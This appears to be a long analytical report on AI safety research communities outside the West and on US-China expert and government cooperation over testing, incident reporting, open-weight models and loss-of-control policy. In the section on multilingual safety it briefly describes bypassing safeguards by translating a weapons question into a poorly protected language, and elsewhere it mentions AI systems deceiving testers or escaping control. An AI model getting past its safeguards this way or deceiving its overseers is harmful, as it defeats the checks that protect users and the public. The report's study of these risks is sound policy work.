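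So India is no longer a minor contributor by volume, at least in ETO's very broad category. The growth doesn't show how many of these researchers study alignment or loss of control, or whether anyone abroad reads their work. Indian articles average 13 citations, compared with 27 for Japan and 48 for the United States. Some of that gap is due to the articles' age. On the same assumption of steady growth, about 70 per cent of India's articles came out in 2023 and 2024, so they have had little time to collect citations. But China's output also grew quickly, and its articles average 36. ETO's restriction to English probably also helps India, where scientists usually publish in English, more than Japan.

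Researchers in most African and Latin American countries have far fewer resources. At a webinar recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Grace Chege of the ILINA Program in Kenya said that African safety researchers lack specialised chips, cloud computing and money, and sometimes electricity and internet access. They can study models that foreign companies release, but those companies decide which parts to share and with whom.

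People in the rest of Asia, Africa and Latin America don't necessarily group China with their own countries. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) excludes China and Singapore from the "Global South", a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Segun and colleagues call the activities of American and Chinese companies in Africa "something of a digital land grab", and mention Huawei's plans to spend $430 million on data centres there. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* notes that China's AI exports to Africa, Asia and Latin America have grown significantly over the past decade. A researcher in Nairobi might therefore see an agreement between Beijing and California as a deal between two suppliers of AI.

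### Singapore as host

Singapore has close research ties with China and works easily with American companies and Western governments, which helps explain why scientists from both sides meet there. ETO's *Singapore's no exception* compares how much AI research five Asia-Pacific places did with China and with the United States from 2016 to 2021. Only Singapore did more with China than with the United States at both the start and the end of that period. South Korea and Taiwan did more with the United States throughout, while Japan and Australia went from doing more with the United States to doing more with China.

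Singapore already had strong research ties with China, but its joint research with China grew more slowly than that of South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. These figures are now five years old and cover all AI research, so they help explain why Chinese scientists had colleagues in Singapore but are weaker evidence about safety research.

Singapore also belongs to the government testing network, which does not include China, but has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its neutrality makes it a useful meeting place, because Chinese researchers who are unsure of getting an American visa can go there, and company staff can meet competitors without appearing to visit a rival power. The 2026 Singapore Consensus had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese companies.

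Singapore provided organizers and writers as well as the venue. Bengio and colleagues list three people from Singapore on the 14-member steering committee, and two of the seven writing coordinators work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency. About 30 of the 120 people named in the document work in Singapore, more than work at Chinese institutions.

Singapore may also have influenced the choice of questions. The organisers of the 2026 meeting added the companion report on AI agents because companies were deploying them quickly and wanted guidance. In a paper for the government network, the Singapore AI Safety Institute examined the related problem of how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it. A hospital's booking assistant, for example, might combine a model with patient records and the ability to cancel appointments. To test it, evaluators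 would have to decide which failures matter in that hospital, build a realistic copy of the assistant's working environment, and examine both its results and how it reached them.

These are sensible questions for a country that buys and adapts far more frontier AI than it builds. But many people elsewhere were also worrying about agents in 2026, so Singapore was only partly responsible for putting agents on the agenda.

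### Southeast Asia and India

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, mostly trains officials and young policy researchers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* describes AI Safety Asia's pilot programme, a 12-week fellowship that was due to start in the Philippines and Indonesia. The fellowship teaches junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia to do policy research and manage AI risks. AI Safety Asia says it has engaged more than 2,000 people who work on AI governance, but that figure could presumably include people who came to only one event.

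Two of its staff wrote *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) with Chinasa Okolo, then of Brookings. The study found that some countries in the region were much better prepared than others. Chua and colleagues hoped that examining the differences would help the region coordinate its training, research and handling of catastrophic risks. They therefore accept a large part of the Western agenda, but complain that people from the region are often missing from the discussion.

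*AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) makes a similar complaint, and Jam Kraprayoon gave an example of what outsiders miss at the Brookings webinar. Criminal networks run huge scam centres in places such as Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people work as operators. Cloned voices and automated phishing messages could make these scams much more effective. Someone in London can test whether a model writes a persuasive phishing email, but judging whether a better email would make much difference to the gangs takes knowledge of how they recruit, divide up the work and choose victims.

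In India, Urvashi Aneja's research organisation, Digital Futures Lab, has tried to build a larger alliance. She launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at India's AI summit on 20 February 2026. Her founding partners include the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, which works on African AI policy, and ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes five projects planned for the first year:

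- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of the harms that AI does to women and of other gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools give doctors and other clinicians what they need

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained at the launch why translation alone isn't enough. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken might use words that literally mean "thrown away water". A health chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A test that used only standard English questions, or word-for-word translations of them, would not reveal the problem.

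None of the five projects is mainly about loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the responsible AI centre at the Madras institute, also warned that several AI safety networks were starting up at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He wanted them to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that need work across borders. His worry is reasonable because so few specialists are available, and the same people can end up attending launch events instead of doing research.

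### Training researchers in Africa and Latin America

ILINA is the clearest example of an African group that shares the concerns of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ILINA Program (2024) describes a 12-week undergraduate seminar, held in Nairobi and online, and a research fellowship. Some of its alumni went on to fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

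The research topics in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* would fit easily into a Western programme. They include preventing large biological attacks, using existing law to stop AI catastrophes, and persuading governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risk. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) had already taken up a similar question in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, asking whether countries that don't build frontier AI could still influence how others govern its catastrophic risks. They started from the belief that developers who keep adding computing power and data will eventually create very capable systems, whose goals may conflict with human values.

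This is good evidence of shared causal beliefs, but ILINA also selects people to work on these ideas and pays them. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* is a request to donors for stipends of $12,000 a fellow, comparable with those at other fellowships on existential risk. A talented law student in Nairobi with few other offers might choose the topic for the money. So might a student in Berkeley, though students there usually have more alternatives.

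Cape Town has more technical work. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship there in 2026 on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the fellowship accepted about one in 100 applicants and had ten fellows, from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India, Brazil and China. One fellow, Omer Abead, designed a test of whether an AI agent knows when it may pass private information to other agents. Another, Akash Kundu, studied how AI systems might cooperate because they are similar. Two others built a tool to explore whether agents can represent people's views faithfully in a group discussion.

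The Cape Town fellows were doing original research, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, Toronto and elsewhere. None of the eight mentors the foundation named worked at an African institution, and most of the named funders are based abroad. The fellowship connected its members to the international field very effectively, but it will do less for African research if the best of them can find permanent jobs only in London or San Francisco.

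The University of Cape Town has a separate centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with a broader idea of safety. *About the Hub* focuses particularly on synthetic images and disinformation that harm women and girls, but it also describes plans for a course in technical AI safety and workshops on red teaming. It lists positions for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The Canadian and British governments fund the hub.

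In East Africa, much of the AI safety work depends on volunteers. In 2025, AI Safety East Africa taught an introductory course to 40 people from six countries, and 22 finished it. In *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, Kyalo asked donors for $5,000 because the group couldn't follow up on the most promising student projects. The appeal had received no donations with 29 days left.

Latin America has fewer groups that call their subject AI safety, and the name may be part of the reason. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation told the Brookings webinar that the region had no clear definition of AI safety and that "there isn't even a perfect translation for the term in Spanish". *Seguridad*, the obvious translation, can mean both safety and security, like the Chinese *anquan*. Researchers there mostly discuss bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and ITS Rio's work on evaluation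 is part of this tradition. People who work on catastrophic risk may have to leave, as the Brazilian Renan Araujo did when he joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

### The research network of Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh

Araujo also belongs to the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh inaugurated in 2025. It operates under the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which promotes scientific cooperation in the countries of China's Belt and Road investment programme. It is the most promising link between Chinese safety researchers and those in poorer countries, at least judging by its stated aims, which include AI safety, helping countries build expertise and sharing the benefits of AI.

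*The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists 30 expert members of AIR Net, 22 of whom work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. The other eight include one professor in Brazil, one in Russia and one in Germany. Nobody on the list has an African, Indian, Japanese or South Korean employer. Araujo is listed as "originally Brazil", and Sumaya Nur Adan, one of Abungu's co-authors, as "originally Kenya", which suggests that the organisers wanted Latin America and Africa represented but recruited people who work elsewhere.

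AIR Net is more useful for reaching Chinese laboratories. Its members include Yang Yaodong of Peking University, Wei Kai of CAICT and Huang Minlie of Tsinghua, who has signed none of the first four statements from the international dialogues.

Their joint statement lists four duties for researchers, which are to explore different scientific approaches, protect ethical values, take part in policymaking, and listen to and inform the public. It also calls for "a neutral, responsible, and long-term perspective". Experts who want to connect science with government would fit Haas's description. But almost any scientist could sign the statement, because it doesn't explain how AI might cause a disaster or name a behaviour that governments should forbid. It is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared theory than the dialogue statements. The network also plans regular meetings and scientific reports,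 and a report with African or Brazilian lead authors would be far more informative than the member list.

### The criticism of the agenda

Many researchers outside the main centres think people in rich countries chose the field's priorities to suit themselves. Segun and colleagues write that African stakeholders have "limited influence over the emerging global AI-safety governance agenda". They worry that a technical agenda will leave out jobs, elections, dependence on foreign data systems and environmental damage. They point to altered audio and automated accounts that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and to police in Uganda who said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects.

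In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of the policy institute Research ICT Africa distinguishes what a model can do from what happens when an institution uses it. A credit-scoring system can shut informal workers out of borrowing, and a welfare system can wrongly cut off payments with nobody to hear an appeal. "A model can therefore pass every frontier safety evaluation and still produce unsafe outcomes," she writes. The same software may be fairly safe in a country with working courts and a strong data regulator, but dangerous in one without them.

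She thinks the underlying dispute is over "who gets to define what counts as a safety problem". The dispute is partly about evidence. Costa Rica's science minister argued at a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that when a few countries own the AI infrastructure, they also produce the evidence about its risks. Orembo gives the example of machines that have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a mistake testers won't find if they never test the language.

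Critics at the Brookings webinar described other harms. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies feared for Caribbean jobs in tourism and call centres, and wanted safety to include control over local data. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who is of Māori descent and was studying at an Australian university, criticised the Western agenda most sharply. He complained that data centres were using up water and power while the Pacific islands faced rising seas. "We say AI safety is about controlling present damage," he said, and he dismissed preparations for future superintelligent systems as a kind of theology.

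The criticism fits the international documents fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report* no longer covers bias, privacy or environmental damage. Two of the policy areas in the Singapore Consensus concern present harms, but none is mainly about languages or jobs.

Most of these critics don't reject the evidence on catastrophic risk. Orembo calls deceptive models and AI-assisted biological attacks "legitimate concerns". Segun and colleagues organise their list of dangers using the categories of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they say people in the field treat as the gold standard. In Haas's terms, the critics share much of the network's causal theory and some of its standards of evidence, but disagree with it about which harms deserve the most attention.

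The two agendas overlap most on language. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), a research review, reports that safeguards weaken sharply when people write in languages with little training data or mix two languages in a sentence, and that fixes made in English often fail to carry over. A Yoruba speaker may therefore get worse protection from abusive or false answers. An attacker anywhere could also translate a question about weapons into a poorly protected language, then translate the answer back. Even laboratories that care only about catastrophe would therefore have a good reason to pay African researchers to test their models.

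### The reply that catastrophe would reach everyone

Abungu and colleagues agree that AI developers neglect poorer countries, but conclude that those countries should pay more attention to future systems. They expect the coming dangers to be worse versions of familiar ones. Companies that moved call centres and other online work abroad for cheap labour might automate it and bring it home. Governments with a history of repression could watch and censor people more thoroughly, and their courts and civil society are often too weak to stop them. More capable AI could also make armed conflicts deadlier, manipulate people who trust technology, and spread Western values at the expense of local cultures.

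The last danger Abungu and colleagues discuss is misalignment, which they describe in much the same way as the Peking University survey. They warn that it could cause mass death or human extinction, even in countries that had no part in building the system. They add that extinction would betray the concern for future generations found in many communities of the Global South, so they don't treat the argument as purely Western.

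They also doubt that these countries could protect themselves at home, because people can get round a national block on foreign AI services and the data centres are usually in another country's jurisdiction. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states.

The argument shows that poorer countries are exposed to the danger, but not that they should spend scarce money on it. A health ministry with a small budget might reasonably decide that fixing a faulty medical translator will save more lives than lobbying a California company that can ignore it. The argument is more persuasive for researchers and diplomats, whose time costs less and who can press for a say in international rules while others deal with present harms.

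*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) argues that AI safety also matters to countries that have not yet met their basic needs, because disinformation and surveillance are already problems and dependence on foreign technology is growing. It also argues that disinformation can weaken democratic oversight, which would make it easier for a few states or companies to use AI to concentrate power later. On this view, protecting a Kenyan election also helps prevent a larger disaster. That seems right for the abuse of power, but election monitoring would do little to stop a misaligned system built abroad.

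### Who sets the questions and drafts the texts?

Researchers in Singapore influence both their own documents and the shared international ones. Researchers elsewhere in Asia, Africa and Latin America usually have more influence over their own. The 21 steering committee members and writing coordinators of the 2026 Singapore Consensus all work for organisations based in Singapore, China or the West. One contributor came from Japan's safety institute and two came from South Korea's. India had Aneja and someone from its IT ministry. Stephanie Kasaon of Action Lab seems to have been the only contributor from an African organisation, and no contributor appears to work for a Latin American organisation.

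The government testing network shows a similar pattern. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first joint guide to good practice, but the three papers they published alongside it came from Singapore, Canada and France. Japanese, South Korean and Kenyan staff may have worked on the guide, which would be a more meaningful contribution than attending the meeting.

India has had some success in setting the agenda from outside the network. According to Abhishek Singh of the government's India AI Mission, companies at its 2026 summit agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. The Indian government chose a subject that earlier summits had largely neglected. It is not yet clear whether the companies will change models that test poorly in languages such as Tamil.

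The same few African researchers keep appearing. Abungu and Adan wrote about catastrophic risk in 2023, and both co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* with Kasaon and 22 others. Two apparently opposed groups, one worried about extinction and the other about present harms, therefore share members. Counting researchers by employer hides some of this African influence, because it classes both Adan and Jane Munga as Western. Adan was at Oxford when the African agenda appeared. Munga, whom the Carnegie Endowment credits as an author on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, works in Carnegie's Africa programme.

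A researcher who has to work in Oxford or Washington to be heard is a poor substitute for a laboratory in Nairobi. Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Orembo also favours a regional institute, because few of the continent's 54 countries could afford a good one alone. The language tests would probably be the quickest way for African researchers to join the wider network. If the institutes in London and Singapore began using the tests on new models, African researchers would help decide what counts as a safe result.

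## Do they want the same policies, and do governments listen?

Chinese and Western experts want many of the same policies on testing, incident reporting and dangerous capabilities. They disagree about open-weight models, chip exports, slowing development and who should be in charge. Both governments now use some of the experts' language, and they began official talks on AI in 2026, but there is little proof that scientists persuaded them to do either.

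### What experts on both sides support

Haas's fourth criterion, a common policy enterprise, requires experts to push for the same policies. Testing before release has the widest support. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have called for it in signed IDAIS statements. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, made a similar case in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* in August 2026. She thought China and the United States could agree on what developers should test before release and how to classify the risks, and proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly.

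Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants China and the US to exchange methods for evaluating and attacking models, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But she said China wouldn't accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Her objection is to who writes the tests, and an American official would probably object to tests written in Beijing for the same reason.

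Incident reporting also has supporters in both countries. Xiao worries that one government could mistake a malfunction in another's AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese agent accidentally disrupted an American power company, officials in Washington might have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. She suggests that each government start by naming emergency contacts, who could later become part of a crisis line. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in their report for the World Internet Conference, which had about 40 expert contributors. According to AI Safety in China, they proposed shared testing tools that would give early warning across borders, and emergency procedures that could suspend experiments or stop people using a model.

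Some experts also want governments to be able to stop dangerous systems. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that China's cabinet should have the power to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He cites warnings from leading AI scientists. Bengio, Yao and their co-authors had already called for governments to have a similar power in *Science* in 2024. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

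Xiao, Cai and Zhou are policy scholars, so their views are better evidence of what people who advise officials think than of what technical researchers think. The technical researchers who signed the IDAIS statements support similar measures, but far fewer of them have explained in detail what they want their own governments to do.

### Comparing American and Chinese documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in what governments and companies had written for domestic readers. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American), including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because officials might have written those for foreign readers.

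Bilingual researchers read each document line by line and marked passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. They adapted their categories from AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy, and collected 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two members of the team then separately rated the overlap on each topic and discussed their differences until they agreed. They didn't measure how often their first ratings matched, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on their judgment.

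| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lacking information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
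| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is on things that hardly anyone opposes. The moderate ratings often cover policies that use similar words for different purposes. For example, CAICT, the ministry think tank, listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than what they could already find on the internet. A Chinese tester might therefore fail a model for mentioning a banned substance, while an American tester might pass it because the answer is in any textbook.

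American and Chinese approaches to outside audits and registration also differ. American companies had promised the White House that they would let independent experts test their models. In China, Alibaba described a neutral third party as an option for companies that couldn't do the testing themselves. Biden's order required companies to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whereas China requires companies to register services that could sway public opinion.

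Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. They thought standards bodies could meanwhile work on ordinary product safety. They also wanted Chinese companies to join industry talks on labelling AI-generated content, and Track 2 groups to compare experiences of model registration.

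The American half of the study quickly became outdated because about 85 per cent of its quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. None of the eight authors listed a Chinese institution. The study compares governments and companies, so it shows where experts might find official support rather than what they believe. The authors also point out that the easiest subjects to discuss may not be the most valuable ones.

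### Open-weight models

Experts in both China and the West disagree over open-weight models, and the split only loosely follows national lines. Bengio is far more worried about open release than Fu Ying, the former vice minister, but the two don't represent national camps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), by European researchers, argues for a middle path between unrestricted release and a ban. Yao and Bengio also took a middle position at the London dialogue, where both endorsed delaying the release of dangerous models.

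Chinese policy has been moving in two directions. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Anthropic's best model on one coding leaderboard within a day. The next day Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But in the same speech he warned about the speed of AI progress. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, thinks people who read the speech as a final decision for openness overlooked what Xi said about security.

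Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that Chinese officials were discussing export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones (summarised in RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors to the Shanghai conference that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) suggest that the laboratories hadn't heard about the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that it was narrower than it sounded.

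The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts a graded system, which would presumably restrict the most dangerous models and leave the rest alone. China introduced new AI export controls by the end of October, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight release. In September, Concordia AI had noted that the Chinese company Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which would give defenders some time to prepare.

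Americans also disagree among themselves, though partly about a different danger. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* describes fears that American companies will come to depend on cheap Chinese models. The China specialist Samm Sacks replies that who runs the server matters more than who made the model. That should reassure a business that worries about its data going to China, but it doesn't address Bengio's concern that a criminal could download the model and run it at home.

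### Chips, slowing down and who should lead

Chip export controls divide people much more clearly by country. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He wanted a narrow dialogue and "maximum pressure" through chip controls, arguing that only pressure would change China's calculations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants tighter controls. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, that the controls make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power will test less thoroughly.

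The Chinese complaint is plausible but self-interested. Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority, so they might use most of any extra chips to train better models. If the US government allowed chip sales only for safety testing and could check how buyers used the chips, few people on either side would have a good reason to object, but checking would be difficult.

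Chips are a more serious problem than open-weight models for Haas's fourth criterion. Experts who disagree about open release may still want the same result for everyone. But no Chinese colleague could easily support an expert's request that Washington keep China behind, even if both fear the same technology. The dispute over slowing development has the same difficulty, because Amodei proposed a slowdown and tighter controls together. Chinese scientists themselves differ on slowing down. Zeng has called for a slower race to superintelligence, while Gao Wen of the Peng Cheng Laboratory puts development first.

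Researchers and governments also disagree about who should lead. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want the United Nations at the centre. Cai says that global AI governance can't be a closed club of a few powers, but scholars at CICIR, an influential Chinese foreign policy institute, think only China and the United States have the resources to lead. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight. China also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai.

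A technical body might be easier to agree on than a political one. Graylin reports that several people in Shanghai told him, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluations modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is close to the international body that IDAIS participants have recommended. However, Graylin doesn't name these people, and supporting an idea in conversation doesn't commit anyone to acting on it.

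### Loss of control in China's official frameworks

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best place to look for the experts' influence, because TC260, the standards committee, has revised it every year since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI, guides the work. The framework isn't binding, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, it may indicate which technical standards, and possibly regulations, will follow.

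TC260 and China's computer emergency centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. Research organisations and leading companies helped to draft it, according to Lin (2025) in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. The drafters added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. In a commentary on the regulator's website, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab called the change a "major leap". He said the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the text covers misuse and loss of control, the two main dangers raised in the international dialogues. The drafters also called for shared guidelines on catastrophic risks.

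Official concern seems to have grown since then. In a July 2026 speech quoted by MIRI, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A leading AI safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". In early September, the Cyberspace Administration raised loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks, according to Concordia AI. Version 3.0 of the framework, which warns about self-improving AI, came out later that month.

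CAICT had different priorities. In November 2025, two months after version 2.0, it published a 58-page report that ranked AI risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they were and how mature the technology was. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, because they do limited harm but are likely. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence because, although the harm would be extreme, it considered this unlikely in the near future and the technology immature. For this risk, it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

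This is a defensible way to set a budget, and many Western academics in Field's survey would probably agree with the result. The weakness is that officials can raise the priority of data leaks after a bad year, but they might be unable to correct their priorities after an AI system had permanently escaped control. CAICT put its effort into dangers it could already measure. It tested 15 Chinese coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. It rated nine models as medium risk and two as high.

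The ranking is a year old, and CAICT may have changed its view. But Graylin found much the same attitude in July 2026. People close to Chinese regulators told him that "safety" still meant mainly security and control of information. He concluded that foreign proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed, and that proposals about terrorists and criminals had a better chance.

### Influence or similar wording?

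The case for expert influence on the framework is that people who held the belief had access to the drafting, and the text moved closer to their view. Shanghai AI Lab studies loss of control, and one of its researchers explained the new principle to the public. Its director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of TC260's AI safety working group in March 2026, six months before version 3.0. But there is no account from an official, or early draft, showing that a particular argument changed the wording. The regulator might also have decided on the principle first and then asked a respected researcher to explain it.

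Similar wording is much weaker evidence. Chinese officials have long called for technology to be "secure and controllable", which can mean free from foreign suppliers or obedient to the state. Xi's demand that AI remain under human control repeats the ethical norms that Xue Lan's committee published in 2021, before IDAIS existed. Xi's wording therefore probably came more from Chinese advisers than from the dialogues, although Xue himself later joined international work on AI risk.

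Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260's standard for generative AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft did not. A Chinese white paper on arms control from November 2025 appears to be the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the combined risks of AI and chemicals. Its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats didn't mention AI. If scientists' warnings had been the main reason for including chemical risks, the section on biological threats would probably have mentioned AI too. AI Safety in China offers the simpler explanation that China had just helped to host an international workshop on AI and chemical safety and wanted to draw attention to it.

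Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that academics argue intensely about AI governance but seem to have little effect on policy. The World Internet Conference is an example. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report warned about threats to human survival, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. AI Safety in China points out that TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies don't explicitly address frontier risks. A binding rule requiring companies to test for loss of control before release would be far better evidence of expert influence than another mention of that risk in a voluntary framework.

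The US government has been just as selective. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI on its first day and later removed the word "safety" from the name of the American AI safety institute. In June 2026 it issued a new executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao's summary of them covers cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious groups. Officials in both countries seem more willing to act on risks from how people use AI than on the risk of AI acting on its own.

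### From Geneva to the new dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments reportedly sent different kinds of experts, which would have made a technical discussion difficult. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years.

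Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Fudan University (2026) welcomed the meeting as a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but at the end of August Xiao still described them as something to prepare for. She complained that Washington was threatening sanctions while asking for cooperation, and that Beijing had not published an agenda of its own.

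The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi met again later that month, the American side announced a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks on the technology's risks and benefits.

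In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Xiao and Cai had asked for both. More talks were due that month, but as of 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

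Neither government appears to have announced a formal role for scientists. Holding the first session within trade negotiations put economic officials, who don't test AI models, in charge of it. It may also make it harder to keep chips out of the discussion. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, had recommended discussing chips in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and safety groups know most about frontier AI but only governments can act in a crisis. If Beijing warned Washington that a widely used model had learned to deceive its testers, the warning would be of little use unless the recipient could quickly reach someone able to check it.

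Experts have had a chance to influence the agenda informally. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended misuse by non-state actors as a topic in 2025. In February 2026, Tsinghua CISS discussed it with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich, and it published a report on the subject in March. In May, Bessent made addressing the problem his main aim for the official talks. But by then American officials also had their own reason to raise it, because Anthropic had held back its Mythos model to keep hackers from exploiting it. The experts may have given officials the subject without causing the talks. They have kept offering suggestions, most recently at a Brookings discussion in October that China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered.

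### Did rivalry keep the experts out?

In his College of William & Mary thesis, *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) applies Haas's theory to the AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He argues that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but that great-power competition limited its influence. In his account, the Biden administration was open to safety regulation at first, but political divisions, pressure to deregulate and strategic competition pushed regulation aside. Chinese leaders supported ethical principles for AI and gave some experts a place in official institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

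Rivalry accounts well for the disputes over chips and slowing down, but it is less convincing as a general explanation because some of the obstacles Kalish describes are domestic. The Communist Party would want chatbots to follow its line, and American companies would lobby against regulation, even if the other country had no AI industry. His study also ends in 2024, after which the two countries restarted official talks and China's regulator paid more attention to loss of control, even as competition became fiercer.

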